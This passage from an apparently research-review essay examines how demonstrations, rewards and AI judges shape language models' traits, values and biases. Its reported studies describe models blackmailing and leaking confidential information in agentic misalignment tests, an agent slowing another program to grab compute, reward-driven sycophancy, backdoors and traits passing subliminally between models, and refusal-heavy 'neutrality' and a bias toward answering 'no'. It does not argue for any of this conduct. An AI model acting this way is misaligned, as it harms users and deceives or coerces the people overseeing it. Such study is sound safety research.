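Companies with closed models disclose less. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it still hires workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which also covers Opus 5, lists preference data, user feedback and synthetic text, some of it from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Neither document gives the proportions, so they show that human rating continues but not how much it influences the model compared with the judgments of other models.

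People still write the constitutions, and in Anthropic's work on teaching Claude reasons, they also wrote the instructions Claude used to produce its advice. A few pages of human writing can therefore influence millions of words of training data, and a model's own habits determine whatever those pages don't specify.

### Why deleting bad examples can fail

A developer who trains on a teacher model's answers can delete the bad ones. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported that this often works surprisingly poorly. The team had already concluded in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together.

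It studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT. The model expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and used blackmail in a version of the agentic misalignment test. OLMo 3 showed none of these after its own SFT. To find the cause, the team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's demonstrations, changing only who wrote the answers.

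The doubts about the date and the blackmail persisted with answers from a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with OLMo's original answers. The distress, however, declined when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference to it.

The team then tried to find which answers were responsible. For 540 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two teachers' answers involved role-play. The student blackmailed when trained on Gemini's answers to those prompts and OLMo's answers to the rest, but not when the team swapped the two teachers. The same pattern held for the student's doubts about 2026 and the 734 prompts on which an answer mentioned a date. Yet deleting either group of prompts from the Gemini-written data hardly changed the trait.

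In the example of the missed party, deleting the cruel demonstrations eliminated cruelty because the calculation covered only one question. A real model also uses what it learned from other questions. If the remaining 9,460 answers come from a teacher with a certain character, the student can infer how that teacher would have answered the deleted prompts. Replacing the cruel answers instead of deleting them shows the student a different way to respond. After a deletion, the DeepMind team isn't sure whether students handle such prompts by inferring a whole character or by extending milder examples of the trait that the filter missed.

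The team interprets the blackmail as something that came with Gemini's readiness to play roles. If so, a filter for threats would miss the cause, since harmless role-play contains no threat. This interpretation also fits Anthropic's suspicion that models treat such tests as the opening of a dramatic story. It gives less reason to expect blackmail in situations that don't resemble fiction, and the team calls the scenario highly contrived.

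Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1 percent of the data, was also enough to increase blackmail. The finished OLMo model is a weak comparison because it almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail. But Gemini trained on OLMo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students and was the least likely to take it.

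Filtering also failed in a study of models that use tools. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an agent at work, some of which included harmful steps. In one record, an agent analyzing students' submissions slowed down another program to free up computing power. Dixit trained one version of Llama 3.3 70B on these records, another on the same records with the harmful steps removed, and a third on records that Gemini had written as harmless from the start. The table shows how often each version leaked confidential information in an agentic misalignment test.

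| Training data | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| Same records, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Written as harmless by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Written as harmless by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |

The instruction to write about a badly behaved agent apparently affected the whole record, including the innocent steps. Dixit doesn't know whether the effect comes from the wording or the order of the actions. The test also used only one prompt for each scenario, so the exact rates may not hold for other prompts. Still, a developer who inspected the filtered records one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

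The filter may even add to the problem. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher's trait may affect which of its examples pass the filter. An auditor could then approve every remaining example and miss a pattern in the set as a whole.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can sometimes pass on a trait to a student model through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025, called it subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that hinted at the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student then named the teacher's favorite animal more often than a student trained on numbers from an ordinary model. The same method passed on misaligned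 behavior.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect with 10,000 sequences per student. In one case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student. A simple classifier trained to tell numbers from a teacher with the trait from ordinary ones did barely better than chance, so a filter would have had little to detect. The effect was weaker for chess moves than for numbers and almost absent in another model, Ministral 8B. For a few animals, students chose the animal less often after training on numbers from the teacher that preferred it.

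Larger datasets can make the trait more specific. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 1,000 examples from a teacher that loved tigers might produce a student that preferred lions. They tested 16 animals, and the intended animal stood out from all the alternatives for 2 of them with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. They also used a teacher instructed to be evil, whose training examples never mentioned the trait. Human annotators judged 12 percent of the student's answers unsafe after 10,000 examples and 38 percent after 40,000, compared with 3 percent for a control. A check on a small sample of training data could therefore miss a problem that appears at full scale.

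How much this matters for commercial training is in dispute. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest when that set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent without one. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether LoRA explains the original results with OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

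Some hidden traits also pass from teacher to student more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that knowledge of test questions reached students through every type of data tested, but a backdoor (a hidden trigger that made the teacher refuse) passed only weakly through the teacher's written answers.

Google DeepMind concludes that subliminal learning doesn't explain its Gemini results. Subliminal learning typically requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The students also doubted the date less than their teachers did and blackmailed more, so they didn't simply take on their teachers' traits.

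The difference in starting models doesn't by itself rule out subliminal learning. Dong and colleagues detected some transfer between model families, although *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found it substantially weaker than transfer within one model. Stronger evidence against subliminal learning is that the content of the Gemini data mattered. Answers involving role-play affected blackmail, and answers mentioning dates affected doubts about the date, whereas number sequences have no such connection to owls.

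### How rewarded habits become demonstrations

A teacher's habits may come from people's writing, but they may also come from the rewards used to train it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often, usually in metaphors. A personality called "Nerdy", which users could choose, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but two thirds of the mentions.

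In 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. During training, use of these words grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It describes a loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, the model's outputs become demonstrations, and the next model imitates them.

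GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more than its predecessor, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. This doesn't show how much imitation contributed, because GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the cause, and the old reward may have affected it directly. The creature words were easy to count, but if a reward had favored slightly more flattering answers, OpenAI would have had no single word to search for.

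The party example shows how large the effect of such a loop could be. Suppose a developer uses the model optimized with β at 0.1, which flatters in 79 percent of its answers, as a teacher. A student that imitates it perfectly will flatter just as often, although the original human writers flattered only 30 percent of the time and the student never learned from a comparison. If the developer then optimizes the student for the same raters at the same β, flattery rises to about 97 percent. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it now ties the model to a starting point that already flatters. The two rounds have the same effect as a single round with β at 0.05.

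Model-written demonstrations make it harder to tell where sycophancy comes from. In the comparison of open models after each training stage, SFT generally added more sycophancy than preference optimization did. One of those model families, OLMo 3, was trained on demonstrations from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Some of the sycophancy its SFT added may therefore have come from the rewards used to train those models rather than from human writing. Separating the two sources would require repeating the SFT with human answers to the same prompts.

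### Rubrics that reward agreement

When a model judges the comparisons, the developer can at least read its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when those instructions emphasize an attractive value, such as empathy, supportiveness or social harmony. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each of 20 values, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics defined the value partly as agreement. Under the social harmony rubric, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

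For each value, the researchers also prepared a rubric that prioritized its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each of the 40 rubrics, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF and a language model as judge. They measured how often each version agreed with users when it should have corrected or challenged them.

| Judge's rubric | Average inappropriate agreement |
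|---|---|
| Emphasizes the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasizes the opposite | 36.93% |

The gap between the paired rubrics averaged 2.95 points and was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. The average gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, so a longer run might have widened it further.

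The experiment shows that a rubric for a good quality can also reward agreeing, and that training will strengthen this effect. The figures don't show how much sycophancy model judges usually cause in the models they train, because the researchers started from about 3,600 values and picked ones that a language model had identified as likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. When they chose 20 values at random instead, some of the gaps were positive and some negative. They also tested only one small model.

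In the missed-party example, a judge told to reward empathy might prefer the answer that says the user had every right to rest, even though candid advice could show as much empathy for the friend. A developer could correct this by rewriting the rubric, whereas a human rater's taste for reassurance isn't written down anywhere. But rewriting helps only with what the rubric states, not with the habits the judge has from its own training.

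### AI judges on moral questions

A model can learn to imitate a judge's taste in writing instead of its moral judgment. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a small language model from Google, on human labels from the ETHICS collection, then trained it further with PPO using AI feedback. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55 to 79 percent on virtue ethics and from 52 to 63 percent on commonsense morality. PPO lowered both almost to their starting values, whether the reward came from a trained reward model or directly from a larger language model.

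The researchers found that both kinds of judge gave low scores even to well-reasoned answers, and they suspect that the model learned to get higher rewards by giving generic ones. Their reward models had seemed to work, but the test paired justifications by Gemini 1.5 Pro, always marked as chosen, with justifications by Llama 2, always marked as rejected, so a reward model could pass by recognizing Gemini's style. The result is a reason to be wary of checking AI judges this way, but it doesn't fairly compare them with human judges, because no version of the model learned from human preference comparisons.

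Alizadeh and colleagues went further by training a reward model without a separate judge or human labels. They used the self-labeling algorithm that had brought out moral recognition in base models. The material came from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday behavior, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice.

The algorithm labeled 4,000 examples. The team trained a first reward model on these, used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples, and trained the final reward model on the full set. The final model matched human moral judgments on new examples 71 to 75 percent of the time, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. The team then trained one assistant with each of these two reward models. The assistant trained without human labels won 71.7 percent of direct comparisons with the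 other, though the researchers give few details of how they judged these.

Having a model judge the comparisons saves human labeling, but the moral signal still comes from people, because the labels draw on what the base model learned from human writing. The reward model then carried what the base model had learned by imitation into the training on comparisons. The accuracy figures measure agreement with crowdworkers, so they can't show whether the model's labels are better than theirs when the two disagree.

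Consistent labels can also be wrong. If most writing on a subject shares a prejudice, labels that repeat that prejudice will be easy to predict from one another. Alizadeh and colleagues tested for this with statements that various groups of people have particular human rights. The algorithm mislabeled 4.1 percent of the statements, compared with 12.0 percent for the base models' direct answers and 9.9 percent for the chat models'. The improvement was smallest for statements about religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

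## Which training stage sets a model's stance on contested questions

Alizadeh and colleagues could check their labels for statements about human rights because few people dispute the answers. On abortion, immigration and the death penalty, where people disagree, researchers measure a model's stance, meaning whether its answers support a position, oppose it or stay neutral, and try to find the training stage that produced that stance.

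*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early study, compared language models' answers to US opinion survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models tuned with human feedback leaned further toward the views of liberal, well-educated people than base models did, and the models reflected the opinions of people over 65 poorly. Those models are long obsolete, and because the study compared base models with finished ones, it couldn't show whether demonstrations or preference comparisons had moved the opinions.

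### Following stances through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the models themselves and measured the models' stances during training. They took 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics, from PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values. One question is whether "we" should close the gates and stop immigration.

Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the team averaged these probabilities over all the answers on a topic. The effect of a training stage is a simple difference:

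drift = average probability of a stance after the stage − average probability before it

Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 92 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93 percent of 25,000 answers.

The team took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and fine-tuned each on one of two public sets of demonstrations. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from conversations between people and ChatGPT. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 examples that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 written by people.

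On immigration, training on WildChat made the smallest Llama model 38 percentage points more neutral. Neutrality came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training, roughly the point of the first saved checkpoint, so most of the change may have happened earlier. Training the same base model on Alpaca made it only 1 point more neutral and 15 points more supportive of immigration.

The models' stances reflected their training data. Among the examples related to the test questions, GPT-4o classified 72 percent of those from WildChat as neutral and 67 percent of those from Alpaca as supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach a model to follow instructions, so a company could give its assistant political leanings unintentionally.

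However, in a sample of 500 "neutral" WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals and only 38 percent gave a balanced account. A model that learns from them may become neutral on abortion mostly by declining to discuss it.

The speed of the change also calls for some caution, because the team had to add "Response:" to its prompts to get the base models to answer. Some of the early change may reflect the model learning to answer at all, or to refuse, rather than abandoning an opinion it already held.

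### Why ordinary comparisons moved stances less

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimization to the fine-tuned models. They used about 61,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and the same number from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model answers with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that leaves the starting model out of the calculation:

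SimPO loss = −log σ(β × (average log p of chosen tokens − average log p of rejected tokens) − γ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, p is the probability the model gives to a token, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead the rejected one. As the lead grows past γ, training changes the model less and less.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage-point changes in support, neutrality and opposition, in that order, during training on UltraFeedback.

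| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
| Climate action | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That description fits PPO on abortion but not on climate action, where PPO raised support by 20 points and SimPO by 27. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 18 points, more than the 15 points that fine-tuning on Alpaca had added for the smallest Llama model. Preference optimization still moved stances less than fine-tuning on WildChat did at its strongest.

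The researchers' explanation for the smaller changes is a small value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They measured it from the stance probabilities of the two answers:

value gap = √[(difference in support)² + (difference in neutrality)² + (difference in opposition)²]

The gap is 0 when both answers take the same stance and about 1.41 when one clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it. The gap was very small for most pairs in both datasets, which fits the audits that found few direct moral choices in comparison data.

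Neutrality may have fallen in all nine cells because of refusals. A small value gap doesn't explain the drop. If the starting model learned its neutrality from WildChat, many of its neutral answers were refusals, which judges often mark down. Training against refusals would make the model answer more questions, and some of those answers would take a side. The comparisons could then change the model's stance on climate policy even if no judge preferred one climate policy to another.

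### Pairs that take opposite sides

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether preference optimization can change a model's stances when there is a large value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had a Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a value and one opposing it. For a prompt about fighting climate change, the supporting answer listed useful measures, while the opposing one warned of lost jobs and higher living costs. They then made two versions of the dataset, one with every supporting answer marked as chosen and one with every opposing answer marked as chosen.

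The next table gives the average change, over all eleven topics, in the stance that the training favored.

| Model and demonstrations | Favored stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
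| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

DPO on these pairs changed the stances of the WildChat models a great deal. Preference optimization can therefore change a model's values, and the weak effect of ordinary comparisons was due at least partly to the data.

Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO amplifies a stance the model already has but moves it only partway toward one it seldom takes. We would expect this, because the formula for preference optimization rescales the starting probabilities. On immigration, for example, DPO raised opposition by 46 points without making it the dominant stance. But on five of the eleven topics, including abortion with a 90-point increase, DPO raised the Llama model's opposition by more than 50 points, so opposition became the majority stance however low it started.

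PPO barely moved the WildChat models, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it largely preserves what the models learned in SFT. The Alpaca results contradict this. When training favored opposition, PPO moved the Alpaca model by 36 points on average, more than DPO did. PPO may have moved the Alpaca model more than the WildChat models because it can reward only answers a model produces, and a model that readily states opinions may produce more opposing answers than one that refuses. This can't be the whole explanation, since the WildChat model often supported climate action and PPO still raised that support by only 5 points.

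The paper's Alpaca figures also show exactly the same changes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B, on every topic and for every algorithm. Two different models would not match to the last digit, so at least one set is probably a copying error, and the exception to PPO's stability may come from either model.

The labels are also unreliable for one topic, which the researchers named just "racism". Training the Llama model on answers that opposed racism made its answers 15 points more likely to be labeled "oppose" and 18 points more likely to be labeled "support". GPT-4o may have counted some answers in favor of racial equality as support.

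### Algorithm, step size and β

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between the algorithms to their objectives. They say the KL penalty keeps a PPO model close to its starting point, while SimPO stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers once it reaches a set margin.

The algorithms also differed in their learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. DPO's was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, and SFT's was 40 times. On the WildChat models, the methods with higher learning rates moved stances further, so the learning rate could explain much of the apparent difference between objectives. The team tested other values of β and of SimPO's margin but reports no test with equal learning rates. Its settings follow common practice, so the results may still predict what a typical developer would see, but they are weaker evidence about what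 PPO or SimPO could do at higher learning rates.

The team's account of β in DPO runs against the usual reading. For PPO, the researchers report that a large β keeps the model near its starting point, as expected. For DPO, they say that a small β does this and a large one lets the model move further, and that their experiments confirm it. The loss points the other way:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × (shift toward the chosen answer − shift toward the rejected answer))

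A shift is the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its starting probability. If raters prefer one answer by odds of 55 to 45, the expression inside σ must equal 0.20 to match those odds. With β at 1, the two shifts must differ by 0.2, but with β at 0.1 they must differ by 2. A small β therefore allows more movement in DPO, as it does in PPO.

Stopping training well short of the optimum could produce the reverse pattern, because β also scales the gradient. But many optimizers cancel most of that effect, and the researchers don't offer this explanation. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a developer who wants to keep a model's stances stable under DPO has better reason to raise β than to lower it.

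### Two groups' opinions in one training set

Unlike the artificial pairs, ordinary training data rarely favors the same side every time. Liu and colleagues varied the mixture of the two sides in their experiment on three base models, and training exaggerated whichever side had the majority, as described earlier. They took the questions and answers from the survey collection that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans; college graduates and people with at most a high school education; and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

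They scored a model by counting the questions on which it gave each group's most common answer:

agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Amplification is how far this score shifts from group 1's share of the answers in the training data toward the majority. If 70 percent of the examples are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats 85 percent of the time, amplification is 15 points. Average amplification over the mixtures tested can't exceed 25 points, because agreement can't go above 100 percent.

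The first two columns of figures below are averages over the three models and three pairs of groups. The last column comes from a separate experiment on political party, in which the team tried to remove an existing leaning. Each model had eleven starting versions with different leanings, and the last column shows how many never reached an even split, whatever mixture the team used in the final stage.

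| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, held-back questions | Versions that never reached balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 | 0 of 33 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 | At most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 | At most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 | 10 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 | 17 of 33 |

On questions the training data covered, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path amplified the majority. The exception was Qwen on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO. On held-back questions, the models also moved toward the majority, but by less than the mixture would imply, so those figures are negative.

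SFT and DPO amplified the majority about equally. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' result for artificial pairs, because here too the chosen and rejected answers came from opposing sides. When the comparisons cover the contested question itself, DPO can reshape a stance about as strongly as demonstrations can.

Amplification persisted when the team trained every parameter instead of using LoRA, when it started from finished assistants instead of base models, and when it added five ordinary test questions to the SFT data for every opinion question. The ranking of the paths is less certain. When the team scored the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers, amplification fell on every path, most of all for SFT. A model that gives the majority's answer a probability of 60 percent counts as fully on the majority's side only when top answers are scored.

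Reversing the order of the answer options exposed a more serious weakness. In most cases it also reversed the effect, so that a model trained mostly on one group's answers now gave answers closer to the other group's. The models had apparently learned in part to choose certain option numbers. Many survey questions arrange their options along a scale, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers can look like a political opinion, even on questions the model has never seen. Finished assistants without this training were also sensitive to option order, but that doesn't support reading the effect as a change in opinion. The experiment clearly shows how training amplifies an imbalance in answers, but it is less clear about how training changes an opinion that a model would defend in its own words. Bhatia and colleagues' test, in which models wrote free answers, is better suited to studying such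 changes.

### What the order of stages changes

SFT came first in every path that Liu and colleagues tested, because the base models had to learn to answer with an option number. Before SFT, they chose the first option at least 95 percent of the time. Bhatia and colleagues also put SFT first, so their finding that SFT establishes a model's values could mean either that demonstrations are especially powerful or that whichever training stage comes first has the largest effect. Neither study ran preference optimization on a base model before SFT, which could distinguish between these explanations.

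Liu and colleagues' second round of SFT erased old leanings that DPO left in place, even though this round didn't come first. This is some evidence that demonstrations have the stronger influence, but SFT's learning rate was again 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. In the check that trained every parameter, the team lowered all the rates but kept the same ratio.

Amplification was much weaker when GRPO came after DPO than when it came before. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO tends to leave a model confident, so the eight answers it samples for each question during GRPO vary less. If all eight choose the same option, their rewards hardly differ and the model learns little.

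The team measured confidence as follows, where k is the number of options and entropy is a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them:

confidence = 1 − entropy / log k

Confidence ranges from 0, when a model gives every option the same probability, to 1, when it is certain. After training on balanced data, confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone, about 0.7 when DPO followed SFT, and above 0.9 when GRPO came after both.

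Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues ran GRPO without one, and it still failed to remove some models' old partisan leanings. Both algorithms learn from answers the model itself produces, so a model that almost always gives the Republican answer will seldom produce a Democratic one for training to reward, with or without a KL penalty.

The high counts in the last two rows of the table could also be due to the amount of partisan training. Models in the three-stage paths received two rounds of it before the final stage, compared with one round in the two-stage paths. The additional training, rather than the combination of DPO and GRPO, may have made them harder to rebalance.

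A model's early leaning can matter even when its final score no longer shows it. Liu and colleagues tried to push versions of Llama 3.1 8B toward Republican answers. These versions had all ended up siding with Democrats but had started out differently. The table shows how often this worked for models with two stages of training.

| Leaning after first stage | Instruction to give the opposing answer | Removing half of the last stage's changes | Further training on 40 opposing examples |
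|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The versions that had first learned Republican answers almost never followed the instruction, but most of their Democratic answers flipped when the team removed half of the last stage's parameter changes. The second stage had apparently hidden the old leaning without erasing it. This resembles how harmless chemistry lessons weakened safety training in Minder and colleagues' models. A developer who tested only the finished model's opinions, or only its resistance to prompts, would have missed the difference.

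### Gemini before and after its later training

The models in both studies were small, and their training was far simpler than a commercial assistant's. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a related comparison on models that people use. It fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using Gemini's own mixture of SFT data. It then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

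The tests covered conduct rather than political opinion. They measured how often the models chose wrongly in alignment dilemmas, how often they noticed they were being tested, and how often they refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. In a programming task, a model had to speed up an algorithm, and a judge model checked for cheating. The team also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymized user prompts and had judge models look for various behaviors, though it warns that many of the detections were probably false.

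The SFT-only and released models scored similarly throughout. This surprised the team, who concluded that Gemini's safety traits come mostly from pretraining and SFT. Bhatia and colleagues cite this as a sign that their own finding extends from values to safety.

The evidence for that is limited. Google DeepMind presents the work as an informal update, does not claim that it holds for other model families, and says that future versions of Gemini may differ. One reader of the post pointed out that it doesn't report scores for the models before SFT, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective. OpenAI's results support this objection somewhat, since rewarding traits such as honesty improved its models' conduct on most other tests. The Gemini comparison may therefore show more about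 what Google's later training was aimed at than about what reinforcement learning can change.

The SFT stage is a sensible place to look for the source of Gemini's habits, so the team planned to work on it. But the team did not test the model's stance on contested questions. A later stage could change a model's answers about immigration without changing its refusal rates.

### Stances from other models' answers

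Like sycophancy, a stance that a model learns from demonstrations may have originated in the preference comparisons used to train another model. ChatGPT wrote the answers in WildChat, and Bhatia and colleagues attribute their neutrality to ChatGPT's tendency to refuse. DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, wrote Alpaca's answers. *Value Drifts* therefore identifies the stage at which a new model picks up a stance, but not necessarily whether the stance first came from human demonstrations or human preference comparisons.

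The same uncertainty may affect Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* notes that once a teacher model has acquired a behavior, such as through reinforcement learning, SFT makes that behavior easier to pass on. A model trained only with SFT could then resemble the released version partly because its demonstrations already reflected earlier reinforcement learning.

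Liu and colleagues tested whether a stance can spread through demonstrations that never mention the contested question. They chose pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers and compared the students of opposing teachers.

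On average, students leaned the way their teachers did, whichever test supplied the questions. A preference for option numbers can't fully explain this, because the knowledge test used letters and the mathematics answers were free text. Some transfer also occurred between model families, where subliminal learning is usually weak.

But the effect was small. On the covered survey questions, opposing teachers differed by 63 points in their agreement with the first group, while their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. On held-back questions, the teachers differed by 29 points and the students by 1 to 3.8. A model fine-tuned on another model's math solutions may pick up a trace of the other model's politics, but it is likely to pick up far more from demonstrations that discuss politics openly, as the models trained on WildChat and Alpaca did.

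## How the two methods affect moral judgment and its biases

A model judges badly if its verdict changes when someone rewords the question. Its stance on immigration isn't evidence of bad judgment, because people disagree about immigration for serious reasons. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether rewording changed the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, and compared these models with people.

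### Doing nothing and saying no

People tend to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm allowed by inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In the first of four studies, the four models and a representative sample of 285 Americans faced 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. They also faced 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

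Unlike people, the models also leaned toward answering "no". Separating this tendency from omission bias requires several versions of a question. The table adapts an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, in which your roommate has a serious problem and you have an important meeting.

| Respondent | You are in the meeting. Do you leave to help? | You are in the meeting. Do you stay instead of helping? | You are with your roommate. Do you leave for the meeting? |
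|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the roommate first | Yes | No | No |
| Puts the meeting first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always does nothing | No | Yes | No |
| Always answers "no" | No | No | No |

Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, again found both biases in the models. The second used everyday conflicts from Reddit. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models. A model with this bias might answer "no" both to a user who asks if it was wrong to skip her friend's party and to another who asks if it was all right.

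The same preference for inaction may explain much of why the models seemed more altruistic than people on the problems about the common good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it required doing nothing.

### Where the biases enter

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models as chatbots. Centaur's results show that fine-tuning by itself doesn't produce them.

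The comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimization, because Meta's chatbot had gone through both. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases". Maier is right about detection, because this inconsistency, like covert prejudice, is visible only when answers to different prompts are compared. But failing to detect a bias doesn't necessarily mean that the ratings caused it. Demonstrations could also teach a model to say no if cautious annotators wrote them and included many refusals.

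These tests measure bias as a difference between answers to matched questions, so a pretrained model that answers almost at random will look unbiased. Some of the apparent increase in bias after fine-tuning may come from the model starting to respond to the content of the questions.

An earlier study comes closer to separating the two methods, though for biases that aren't moral. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested three of them. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain, such as $3,000 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. The decoy effect occurs when a clearly inferior third option makes one of the other two more attractive. For each bias, the researchers compared questions that contained the trigger with similar questions that didn't:

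bias score = share choosing the target option with the trigger − share choosing it without

A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction, and a negative score means bias in the opposite direction. The table shows the results for OpenAI's models. Instruction tuning here means SFT on instructions and answers.

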